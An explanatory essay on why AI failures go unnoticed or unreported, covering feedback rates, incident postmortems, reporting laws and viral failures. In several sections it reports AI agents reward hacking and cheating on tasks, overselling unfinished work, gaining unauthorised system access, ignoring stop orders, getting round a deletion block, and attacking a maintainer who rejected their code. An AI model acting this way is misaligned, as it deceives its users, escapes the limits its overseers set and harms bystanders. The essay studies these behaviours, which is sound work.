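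Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. These experiments provide stronger evidence than one user's impressions do that an agent's misconduct can affect the agents that build on its work. They don't measure how often agents hide cheating from users.

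### Why system cards can look better

In a system card, a developer reports its tests of a model at release. Greenblatt writes that the cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 would lead readers to expect very well-behaved models, but that the models seemed much worse when he used them. He thinks the gap has several causes.

One explanation is that his use was unusual. The example of the invented specialist and ordinary user shows that differences in people's tasks and in how readily they notice failures can produce a large gap between honest reports. This also explains why many users are satisfied with the same models.

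He also thinks that Anthropic tuned its models too closely to its own measures and to its employees' experience of using them. If a company keeps adjusting a model until it scores well on certain tests, the score will improve more than the behaviour the tests are meant to measure. Employees' experience may be harder to tune to, but it covers only the tasks that employees do. A reply from an employee of an AI company, who sometimes describes current models as "pretty aligned", gives this some support. The employee already knew about the behaviours but had thought they were rarer. They concluded that Greenblatt's way of working brings out the behaviours more reliably than most uses they had seen.

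Fixed tests can create a gap even without such tuning. Misbehaviour is most common on tasks near the limit of what a model can do, and that limit moves as models improve. A new model may do well on last year's hard tasks while its users have moved on to harder ones. This shift can make a better model look worse in use, and it can also make the developer's test results too favourable.

Greenblatt suggests that these causes don't explain the whole gap, and that commercial incentives or other biases may account for the rest. He has no direct evidence of this and says it is unclear how misleading Anthropic's descriptions were. Anthropic does publish unflattering results. According to the post, the company found that Mythos Preview cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks even when clearly told not to, although it described the model in the system card as the best-aligned it had released. Both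 statements can be accurate if earlier models were worse.

Anthropic has since acknowledged a related problem in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which discusses incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, and says that earlier system cards had described both. Much of heavy users' disagreement with the cards therefore seems to be about how common and serious these behaviours are.

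Market pressure may also be weak where failures are hard to see. Another commenter argues that companies mostly fix the problems customers can point to, and that customers have nothing to complain about when work only looks successful. The commenter still expects some pressure, because people might notice that a more reliable model's products were better even if they couldn't say why.

### Objections to the account

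Greenblatt's post describes one user's experience with tasks he chose himself. He doesn't give the total number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a failure rate, and the examples he remembers are probably the striking ones. His comparison of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 is also uncertain. He saw much more cheating from Opus 4.6, but around the time it came out, he had started giving the models more of the tasks that encourage cheating.

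Other users describe similar failures. One commenter writes that several times a week, Opus 4.6 broke code and then said the failing test was an older problem, almost always without checking. The commenter also never saw it complete a refactoring that involved more than about 100 places in the code. These reports make it less likely that Greenblatt's setup alone was to blame, but people with the same complaint are more likely to comment on such a post than people without it. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a larger collection of public user reports from Reward Hacking in the Wild, labels only 6% of its incidents as reward hacking.

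Users can also overestimate or underestimate how much an AI has achieved. The developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Greenblatt describes the same kind of mistake in his own work, where progress often seemed good until he looked again later. His later judgement is probably better because he had seen more of the results, but he had no comparison with the same projects done without AI.

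It is harder to tell whether the models could have done better. A model may leave out part of a task because training rewarded it for doing so, or because it lost track of the instructions. Greenblatt says he often can't tell which. A model that names a flaw as soon as someone asks can recognise the flaw. But the question directs its attention to possible flaws, so the answer doesn't prove that the model had recognised the problem when it wrote its report.

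Some failures on hard tasks look more like lack of ability. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release. The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had evaluated, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. In a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success. A model that honestly pursues the wrong measure can produce a report as misleading as a dishonest one.

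The cause of a failure affects how to fix it, though not whether it is counted. If the problem is lack of ability, more capable models should help, but if training rewards convincing reports, they may just write more convincing ones. One commenter thinks honest mistakes could be the more serious danger, because a model that believes its own wrong answer gives a reviewer fewer signs of error to find.

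The AI company employee mainly objects to calling such models misaligned without also saying what they don't do. The employee argues that current models don't scheme against their developers or pursue harmful goals across many situations, and that they generally admit mistakes when asked directly. Greenblatt agrees with much of this but is less sure that developers would detect rare attempts at concealment. The two disagree less about the everyday failures than about how reassuring it is that worse ones haven't appeared.

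Another commenter, who had spoken privately with a company that supplies Anthropic with training environments, reports that Anthropic had set new rules against some of these behaviours at least a month before the post. Claude Opus 4.7 came out a few days after the post, and the commenter found that it left fewer tasks partly done. This is also one user's impression, but it suggests that developers can reduce at least some of these failures once they notice them.

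### What more systematic evidence shows

Expert review can expose failures that look like finished work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' own authors rejected both results as research. Among other faults, the agents misjudged what makes research publishable and drifted from their instructions. The papers' authors were unusually well placed to notice these faults because they had already worked on the same questions. Few users could do the same. Two projects are also too few to estimate a failure rate.

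The security company Gray Swan has a much larger set of results on cheating. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios take place in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

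The table gives results for eight models. The figures for the two Claude models and Grok come from a report by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
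| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These rates have a denominator, which Greenblatt's account lacks, and every model faced the same scenarios. They show that cheating varies greatly between current models and that developers can make it rare, at least in this test. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data, which makes it harder for developers to tune their models to the test.

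However, Gray Swan describes its tasks as ordinary, while Greenblatt saw most of the cheating on very hard ones. The test measures only cheating, so a model could score well and still stop early or exaggerate what it has done. Repeating a scenario five times reveals little about other scenarios, and 25 scenarios is a small sample. Even if Gray Swan had drawn them at random from real use, a situation that makes up 5% of that use would have had a 28% chance of not appearing.

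Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspectors and model judges can both be unreliable at detecting cheating, and instead builds shortcuts into tasks so that a program can detect when a model takes one. This test reliably counts how often models take the planted shortcuts, but it can miss other shortcuts.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued, partly from experience with earlier models, that misalignment in its models was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. It acknowledged that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that some misbehaviour may appear only in particular situations and be hard to find. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models'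 abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This supports the general concern that a developer's public documents can give a better impression than its internal evidence would. But the review concerns catastrophic risk, so it can't confirm that models often exaggerate unfinished work.

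Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR says that the company removed nothing and that the conclusions did not change. The review isn't entirely independent of Greenblatt's account either, since he thanks Hua and Barnes among the people who commented on his post or discussed the topic with him.

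### Forecasts and the newest models

In April 2026, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that these behaviours would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models. He gave a 45% chance that they would almost completely disappear. Both forecasts are for tasks as hard for future models as his were for the models he was using. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling their work. He thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks so hard to check that experts often disagree about the result.

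Eight months later, the evidence is encouraging but incomplete. The low cheating rates of the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models and the commenter's report that Opus 4.7 left less work undone both fit the 70% forecast. But Gray Swan's ordinary tasks are easier for these models than the tasks in the forecast. The research projects that Kirgis and colleagues set were closer to the agents' limits, but the rejections don't show whether the agents oversold their work.

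A drop in complaints would not show that the models fail less often, because users would also complain less if the models wrote more convincing reports. A better test would be to give the newest models tasks at the limit of their abilities and have experts fully check a random sample of the results, including those that look successful.

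## Why people who notice a failure often do not report it

The tenant who learns the correct notice period from the landlord could tell the chatbot it was wrong, press a thumbs-down button, write to the company, post a screenshot or contact a regulator. Most tenants would probably do none of these. People mention only a small share of the failures they notice to anyone (s in the formula for recorded failures), partly because they doubt that the system was at fault, that a report is worth the time or that anyone will act on it. Some also fear that speaking up will harm them.

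### Whose fault it was

Users who get a bad answer may blame themselves. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, interviewed 28 non-experts about chatbots and showed them invented conversations in which an AI behaved badly. When asked how AI can be bad, 17 of them pointed to the way people use it, and one called such problems "a people problem." In one conversation, a chatbot revealed that it had been using someone's data for profit, and some participants said the user should have known better.

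Participants blamed users and programmers least when a chatbot gave absurd advice about writing a paper. People may therefore be more willing to report obvious nonsense than a slightly wrong answer, which a badly worded question could have caused. But even after the absurd advice, many participants said they would switch to another model, and others suggested rewording the request. Either could solve the user's problem without the developer learning of the failure.

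A company's response can add to the self-doubt. In spring 2026, users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code complained for weeks that it had become worse. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, then traced the problems to three changes it had made. Anthropic rejected the accusation that it had not been open about them. One developer wrote that "people make you start questioning the quality of your own work".

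### How rarely people press the feedback button

Few people use a feedback button, even though pressing it takes only a second. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied how 372 Google developers used the company's internal coding assistant over nine weeks. The developers could rate every answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They sent about 36,000 messages and gave about 200 ratings (0.6% of exchanges). Only 2% of conversations had any rating.

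The developers' messages contained far more criticism than the rating buttons recorded. A language model classified about 7% of the messages, or roughly 2,500, as negative in tone. Even if all 200 ratings had been thumbs-down, more than nine in ten of these negative reactions would have gone unrated. Human reviewers agreed with 85% of the negative labels they checked, so the classifier's mistakes are far too few to explain the gap. The developers worked for the company that made the tool, so they may have had more reason than most people to help improve it.

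Nam and colleagues attribute the low number of ratings to developers' lack of motivation to interrupt their work, although they did not ask the developers why. Developers who wrote more negative messages were also slightly less likely to be using the assistant a month later. The correlation was weak (0.15), but it fits the idea that some dissatisfied users leave without complaining.

Estimates of how often people give feedback in their messages depend heavily on the definition of feedback. *WildFeedback* (2024) found expressions of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in 12.8% of the WildChat conversations that had more than one exchange. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found feedback in 48.5% of the first 1,000 such conversations. A correction typed into a chat reaches the developer only if somebody analyses the logs.

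Not reporting a failure can be reasonable because almost all the benefit of a report goes to other users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a report takes two minutes and has a one in 1,000 chance of getting an error fixed, and that the fix would save each user ten minutes. The person reporting spends two minutes for an expected saving of 0.6 seconds. If a million people use the system, their combined expected saving is about 167 hours, so the report is well worth making for users as a group.

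In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, respondents highlighted the parts of sample notices that they found helpful or unhelpful. They responded well to reminders that they could give feedback and that it would improve the product, and poorly to general warnings that AI makes mistakes. This doesn't show that reminders would lead many more people to report failures, because approving of a reminder takes less effort than reporting a failure.

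### Whether anyone will act on a report

Many users don't know where to send a complaint that they can't make by clicking a button. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) describes complaint systems as often hard to find and cumbersome, with slow and partial responses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reports that some developers have no channel for reporting harm, and that existing forms do not always include a question about what harm occurred.

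People whose complaints are dismissed or ignored may stop reporting problems. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) reports interviews with 20 regular users of AI companions, chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner. A few had tried to report harmful experiences. One said that a lead developer on a company's forum told users they must have prompted the behaviour themselves, and that the company deleted negative posts. Another got a "wall of legalese" from a moderator, who suggested the user had probably tried to get round the chatbot's rules. A third had filed a formal disability complaint with OpenAI and had heard nothing after more than a month.

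The researchers did not check these accounts with the companies. People with a grievance may also have been more willing to be interviewed. Still, other users who read such exchanges on a forum could reasonably conclude that reporting is pointless, whether or not the accounts are fair to the company.

### What a report can cost the person who makes it

To report a failure, a user often has to reveal what they were doing with the AI. The companion users described strong stigma. One posted a screenshot of an ordinary conversation with a companion and received so much abuse that she deleted it within two hours. She said she also received death threats. Someone in her position has good reason not to publish a conversation in which the companion did something disturbing.

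Confidentiality also discourages reporting at work. A lawyer can't freely share a conversation that contains a client's secrets, and an employee who used a chatbot against company rules would have to admit it to report a failure. Even a private report to Anthropic can expose a conversation to staff who would not otherwise read it, because the company restricts its engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. Reports are therefore likely to under-represent failures in medical, legal and intimate conversations, where mistakes can matter most.

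### How a small design error becomes a reportable harm

Workers may not see it as a failure when a tool is merely too hasty or too vague for the job. They correct the output and carry on, so the problem becomes public only when it hurts somebody.

In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems behind incidents in the AI Incident Database. They asked 202 workers how an AI should behave on tasks the workers knew well, using 12 pairs of opposite traits such as practical and imaginative. They then used a language model to judge, from news reports of 214 workplace incidents, whether the AI had shown a trait that workers did not want and whether the incident would have happened without it. By this measure, an unwanted trait contributed to 179 of the incidents, or 84%.

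In legal research, for example, workers wanted a practical AI but often got an imaginative one that made up references. A lawyer who spots an invented case before filing it loses a few minutes and has little to report. In one South African incident, invented cases reached an urgent court filing, where judges and opposing lawyers could find them.

An AI system can harm people other than those using it. Human resources staff wanted AI that could explain its decisions, but Amazon's system for managing its Flex delivery drivers dismissed people through quick, automated decisions based mainly on punctuality. It penalised drivers for delays caused by traffic or weather. The drivers had a strong reason to complain but could not see how the system worked. Its operators, who could see more, had less reason to complain.

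De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues also surveyed 197 developers and attribute about three quarters of the mismatches to design choices, because these developers preferred the trait workers did not want. This is weak evidence about responsibility, since the surveyed developers may not have built the systems in the incidents. The study also can't show how often mismatches lead to harm, because it includes no cases in which workers tolerated a mismatch and no harm followed.

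### Users who investigate together

Some users do far more than press a report button. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) introduced that term for the way ordinary users detect, question and test harmful behaviour in systems they use every day. The paper collects 15 cases and describes four stages, in which someone notices a problem, tells others about it, tests possible explanations with them and, if all goes well, gets it fixed.

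A researcher posted a picture on Twitter of himself and a Black colleague, and Twitter's software cropped the preview to show only the researcher. Other users posted their own pictures, built on each other's results, and shared evidence for and against racial bias. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it, but people used it in ways the company had not anticipated.

Working together helps people persist, because each new example makes it harder to dismiss the problem as one user's mistake. A financial stake can also help, as when small business owners investigated whether the review site Yelp favoured its advertisers, and YouTube creators tested whether the site was withholding advertising revenue from LGBTQ+ videos. On Booking.com, by contrast, users who doubted the hotel ratings had few ways to talk to each other and mostly acted alone.

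These users also have knowledge that a company's testers may lack. One team spent months looking for gender and racial bias in software that describes images. The team learned from users only after release that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". A computer engineer noticed that Google Translate turned Persian condolences into congratulations when they were addressed to people in certain countries, an error that a tester who does not read Persian would have missed.

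But the people who start such investigations are not typical users. Researchers, programmers, engineers or technology entrepreneurs started nine of the 15 cases. Shen and colleagues began with prominent cases they already knew and found others by searching news and social media, so their collection favours investigations that attracted attention. People without a following may have noticed similar problems and got no response.

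Most of the cases also involved systems that other people could easily test. Anyone could upload the same photograph to Twitter. Chatbot failures are harder for strangers to confirm, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, and the failure may depend on a long conversation that the user does not want to share.

Researchers have since tried to make such reports easier to write and use. In *WeAudit* (2025), 31 of 45 users said a structured form helped them express their thoughts and understand the harm they had found. AI practitioners who read the reports found them useful, and some wanted users to rate how severe each harm was. Other people checked the reports, and on average about 80% of the checkers said they understood why the reporter found the output harmful.

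The researchers understood a few reports that most of the checkers did not. A company that acted only on reports approved by a majority could therefore discard reports of harms that mainly affect a minority. Approval by other users is useful for setting priorities, but it can reintroduce the blind spots that user reports are supposed to correct.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that individual reports can reveal harms, but that somebody has to combine them before anyone can act on them. One rejected loan application could have many explanations, but 500 similar rejections in one neighbourhood may show a pattern that no single applicant could see. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), a survey of tools for examining AI systems, found that few existing tools help auditors find and work with the people affected.

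### Reports that arrive and still get lost

A developer can receive many accurate complaints without recognising what they have in common. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes a case involving Claude. Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but the company could not at first distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August and found three separate bugs.

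The first bug began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests made the problem much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. By then, two other bugs had appeared, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

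The early reports were easy to miss. Suppose, for example, that users complain about 0.5% of normal answers and 5% of answers affected by a bug.

| Share of requests affected | Complaints per 100,000 requests | Change from normal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | |
| 0.8% | 536 | +7% |
| 16% | 1,220 | +144% |

A 7% increase could easily be mistaken for ordinary fluctuation, even though affected users are ten times as likely to complain. The larger increase would be hard to miss.

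Anthropic's bugs were hard to trace because they caused different symptoms on different platforms. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to get the same server for later messages, so some people had persistent problems while others had none, and their reports seemed to contradict each other. The company's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules protected users but also kept engineers from seeing many of the conversations they needed to find the bugs.

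Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive tests and running them continuously on the systems that serve customers. But much the same thing happened with Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company began looking into complaints in early March 2026 but again found them hard to distinguish from normal variation. At first, neither its tests nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems.

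One cause was a bug that affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour. When the user returned, Claude Code kept discarding its earlier reasoning and became forgetful and repetitive. An unrelated change to the display hid the bug in most sessions where employees might have caught it. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause, and credited users who had sent feedback through the product or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce.

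Precise reports take skill to write. A beginner who says that Claude "seems worse" may be describing the same fault as an expert who lists the exact steps that trigger it, but the expert's report is much more likely to lead to a fix. This adds to the bias that Potts and Sudhof found earlier in the process, where skilled users were much more likely to react to a failure at all.

Waves of complaints can also exaggerate a decline. In autumn 2025, users increasingly reported that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had gotten worse, although the company's own use and main product statistics showed no clear sign of it. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the Codex team's investigation. The team improved the product's feedback command so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the hardware that produced it, and was soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day.

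The team found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline, but it did find several smaller ones, including slightly worse results on some older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer. The language bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. People had also begun using Codex with more complicated setups, and more of their sessions were long enough for the system to replace the earlier conversation with a summary, which reduced accuracy. Users who complained were right that something was wrong, but some of the apparent decline may have come from changes in how people used the product.

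### The comparison with drug side effects

Researchers have measured under-reporting in medicine for decades. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared the number of side effects reported to official systems with the number found by other methods. The median share that went unreported was 94%.

The Google developers left a similar share of their negative reactions unrated, but this is probably a coincidence. A thumbs-down takes one click and goes to the company that made the tool, while a drug report usually comes from a health professional and goes to a public authority. A negative message also isn't the same as a failure, and the Google figure leaves out failures the developers did not notice.

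Drug researchers can estimate the true number of adverse reactions, for example by monitoring a group of patients closely, and a given drug stays chemically the same while they do it. An AI system may change several times in a month, so an under-reporting rate measured in March may not apply in April. The medical figure doesn't provide a number by which to multiply AI complaints, but it does show that most cases can go unreported even when trained professionals have a dedicated system for reporting them.

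### How to design a reporting system

Other industries have found ways to make reporting less risky. Wei and Heim examined nine of them in the United States, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides. They distinguish between systems that help people learn from incidents and systems that hold somebody accountable. One system can rarely do both well, because people are less willing to describe their own mistakes to an agency that may fine them.

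The Aviation Safety Reporting System is a good example of a reporting system designed for learning. NASA runs it for the US aviation regulator and has no power over airlines. It can promise anonymity and some protection from liability, which encourages people to report. A similar body for AI could reassure an employee who fears punishment for revealing an unauthorised use of a chatbot, but it would not by itself make reporting worth the time.

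Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from many kinds of people. Farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and laboratories all supply information on pesticide injuries, because no single group sees every injury. Knowledge about AI failures is spread out in the same way. In the shopkeeper's case, an accountant might notice the duplicated hotel bill, but only the developer could tell whether the same error was happening in thousands of other shops.

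### What reporting laws cover

Governments have begun to require reports, but from companies rather than users and only about serious events. The table shows the main duties under three laws. The details for the two US states come from The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days |
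| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| Article 73 of the EU's AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring | Serious incidents | 15 days, or less for deaths and some other cases |

California's definition of a critical safety incident covers events such as a developer losing control of a model that then kills or injures someone. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and includes serious damage to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A hiring system that unlawfully rejected applicants because of their race could therefore qualify in the EU but would be very unlikely to qualify in California.

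None of the three laws would normally require a report about the tenant's misread lease, the shopkeeper's missing receipts or a coding agent that claims to have finished when it has not. This limit is reasonable, because if companies had to report every wrong answer, regulators would receive far more reports than they could read, and the serious ones would be harder to find. But as a result, official reports will contain little evidence of how often AI systems fail at everyday work.

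The laws also depend partly on users, because a company can report only what it knows about. According to Wei and Heim, California's law creates a hotline for reports from the public, and a Chinese regulation from 2023 requires providers of generative AI to give users a way to report problems. These channels help people who don't know whom to tell, but they do less for those who blame themselves, fear exposure or have already switched to another chatbot.

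## Which failures and successes spread in public

Some failures that users never submit through a company's feedback form still become public, usually when someone posts a screenshot on social media. The failures that spread widely tend to be short, funny or alarming, and any reader can see what is wrong with them. The tenant's misread lease would not spread, because nobody can tell that thirty days is the wrong answer without reading the lease. The shopkeeper's spreadsheet is even harder to check, since a reader would need all 400 receipts.

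Surprise also helps both successes and failures spread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 99.9% of 100,000 simple questions correctly and solves 1% of 1,000 open problems in mathematics. If people post only what surprises them, the public sees 100 wrong answers to simple questions and ten solutions to open problems, but not the 99,900 correct answers or the 990 failed attempts at a proof. Someone who knew the model only from these posts could easily conclude that it was better at research mathematics than at simple questions.

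### Glue, strawberries and blueberries

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, short AI-written answers above its search results, to users across the United States. Within about ten days, people were sharing a screenshot of an AI Overview with advice to mix an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. Readers traced the idea to a joke someone had posted on Reddit eleven years earlier.

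On 30 May Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, announced more than a dozen changes to AI Overviews, including limits on the use of satire and of advice from user posts. She also pointed out that many of the screenshots in circulation were fake. But in June, when someone asked how much glue to add to a pizza, AI Overviews again recommended an eighth of a cup, this time because it had misread a news article about the original mistake.

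Reid also said that Google had found content policy violations in fewer than one in seven million of the different queries for which an AI Overview appeared. If the product answered 700 million different queries, that rate would still allow nearly 100 violations, so the screenshots were compatible with a very low rate of this kind of failure. The figure comes from Google itself and covers policy violations, not ordinary mistakes such as a wrong date or a misread source. Neither the figure nor the screenshots can show how often AI Overviews were wrong.

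A famous example is counting the r's in "strawberry". In 2024, many chatbots answered two instead of three. Language models receive text in chunks that are often several letters long, so their input doesn't directly show the spelling. Later models got "strawberry" right, but soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, users posted screenshots in which it said "blueberry" has three b's.

Once a test question is famous, a correct answer to it is very weak evidence of the skill it was meant to test. Thousands of web pages now give the number of r's in "strawberry", so a model can learn the answer without getting any better at counting letters. In a test of 1,000 randomly chosen words, learning that one answer would raise the score by at most a tenth of a percentage point. To find out whether a model still miscounts letters, a tester has to use words that haven't become popular examples.

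The ridicule can also mislead people about a model's other abilities. The LessWrong writer djbinder recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) that a few years ago people mocked leading models for failing to multiply numbers consistently. The criticism was accurate but a poor guide to what AI would soon do in mathematics, where it has since solved dozens of open problems. Dreyfuss and Raux found that people treat failures at easy tasks as strong evidence of low ability, which helps explain why such jokes are persuasive.

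### Agent misbehaviour posted on X

Researchers can also collect public posts systematically, including those that almost nobody shared. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) did this in *Scheming in the wild* for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what the user or developer wants. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which may involve only concealment or only conflict, as when an agent openly ignores an order to stop.

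The study searched X, formerly Twitter, for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI, contain either a word related to scheming or an expression of shock or fear, and include an image or a link to a shared conversation. The search therefore excluded complaints without visible evidence.

| Stage | Posts or incidents left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
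| After a cheap model removed clearly irrelevant posts | 183,420 |
| After Claude Opus 4.6 scored the evidence at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| After merging posts about the same incident | 698 |

In the highest-scoring incident, which scored 8, an agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him for "gatekeeping". Other agents deleted hundreds of emails while their owner was telling them to stop, or got round a block on deleting files. The collection also includes some slow failures. Over several months, xAI's chatbot Grok told a user about nonexistent review queues and ticket numbers for suggested edits to an online encyclopedia. A failure like that can spread once somebody condenses it into a single post, but the user has to discover it first.

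Most of the evidence is weaker than these examples suggest. About three quarters of the incidents (516) scored 5, the lowest qualifying mark, meaning the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or there were some doubts about credibility. Unlike links to shared conversations, screenshots are easy to fake. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told the model to choose the lower score when unsure and to assume an ordinary error when in doubt.

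In a test on 52 posts that two experts had also scored, Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts' consensus slightly better than the experts agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is a good result, but the filter had to find very rare cases. If it wrongly accepted one in 500 of the 183,420 posts, about 370 of the 895 accepted posts would be mistakes. A test on 52 posts is far too small to rule out that error rate.

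It is also hard to tell scheming from incompetence. Google's coding tool Antigravity deleted everything on a user's drive when told to clear the cache. This was a serious failure, but the tool may simply have got the location wrong. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that limited ability could explain many of the more harmful incidents, and they found no catastrophic ones.

### More misbehaviour, more use or more attention?

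The number of incidents rose almost fivefold between the first and last months of the study. The table compares this rise with two broader counts of posts.

| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |
| Posts that passed the first filter | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Separate incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |

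General talk about AI misbehaviour grew by a factor of 1.7, so it can't account for the whole 4.9-fold increase. Dividing 4.9 by 1.7 leaves a factor of about 2.9. Statistical tests show that the increase was much larger than ordinary daily variation would produce, but they can't show what caused it.

Greater use of agents could explain the remaining increase without any change in how agents behave. OpenClaw, an open-source system for running agents, came out in November 2025, and several companies released more capable agents over the following months. If people ran about three times as many agent sessions in February as in October, and each session was as likely as before to go wrong, incidents would also roughly triple, which would account for the remaining increase.

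Attention could also have grown more than the comparison suggests, because the 1.7 figure covers all kinds of posts about AI misbehaviour and interest in agents may have risen faster. A case like the matplotlib blog post may encourage others to publish their own, and users may have learned to attach the screenshots the filter requires. More posts would then pass the filter, which would raise the count of incidents even if the number of failures stayed the same.

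Agents may also have become more likely to misbehave. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list this as a possible explanation, but they can't separate it from the others because they don't know how many agent sessions took place. With that total, a researcher could check whether posted incidents per session had risen, but they could also have risen because people had become more willing to post.

X also attracts many technology professionals and AI enthusiasts, so the collection probably overrepresents failures of coding agents and underrepresents those in healthcare, education and government. Developers may be unable to share logs from their employer's systems, and less technical users may not realise that what they saw was noteworthy. Shaffer Shane and colleagues therefore think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher. They are probably right, but the failure rate cannot be estimated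 without the total number of sessions.

### A viral prompt that mostly failed

Public examples also change what people try, and so which failures they can encounter. In 2023, a ChatGPT prompt template for the image generator Midjourney went viral. Users pasted it into ChatGPT and described a picture, which ChatGPT was supposed to turn into detailed instructions for Midjourney.

In their study of user skill, Potts and Sudhof found variants of this one template in 4,335 of 26,958 WildChat conversations, or 16%. These conversations all date from before October 2024 and made up roughly a quarter of the sample during the 17 months in which the template appeared.

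Using ChatGPT to write Midjourney prompts seems to have been largely unsuccessful, because the prompts often did not match what the user had asked for. People kept doing it anyway. One possible reason is that the prompts were long and full of professional-sounding detail about lighting and lenses, and Midjourney turned almost any such text into an attractive picture. Users who got an attractive picture may not have minded that it differed from their request.

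A fashion like this changes the mix of tasks, so it can distort any statistic calculated from the same logs. Suppose the template failed 80% of the time and all other conversations failed 33% of the time. When people lost interest in the template, the overall failure rate would fall from about 45% to 33%, even if the chatbot had not changed.

Potts and Sudhof found a false trend of this kind in their data. Their model judge rated the user's skill as moderate in 98% of the template conversations, presumably because the template was elaborate. In the full sample, moderately skilled users seem to become less common over time, but these conversations cause that decline. The researchers point out that a company running such a service would want to know about them.

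### Solved problems and unreported attempts

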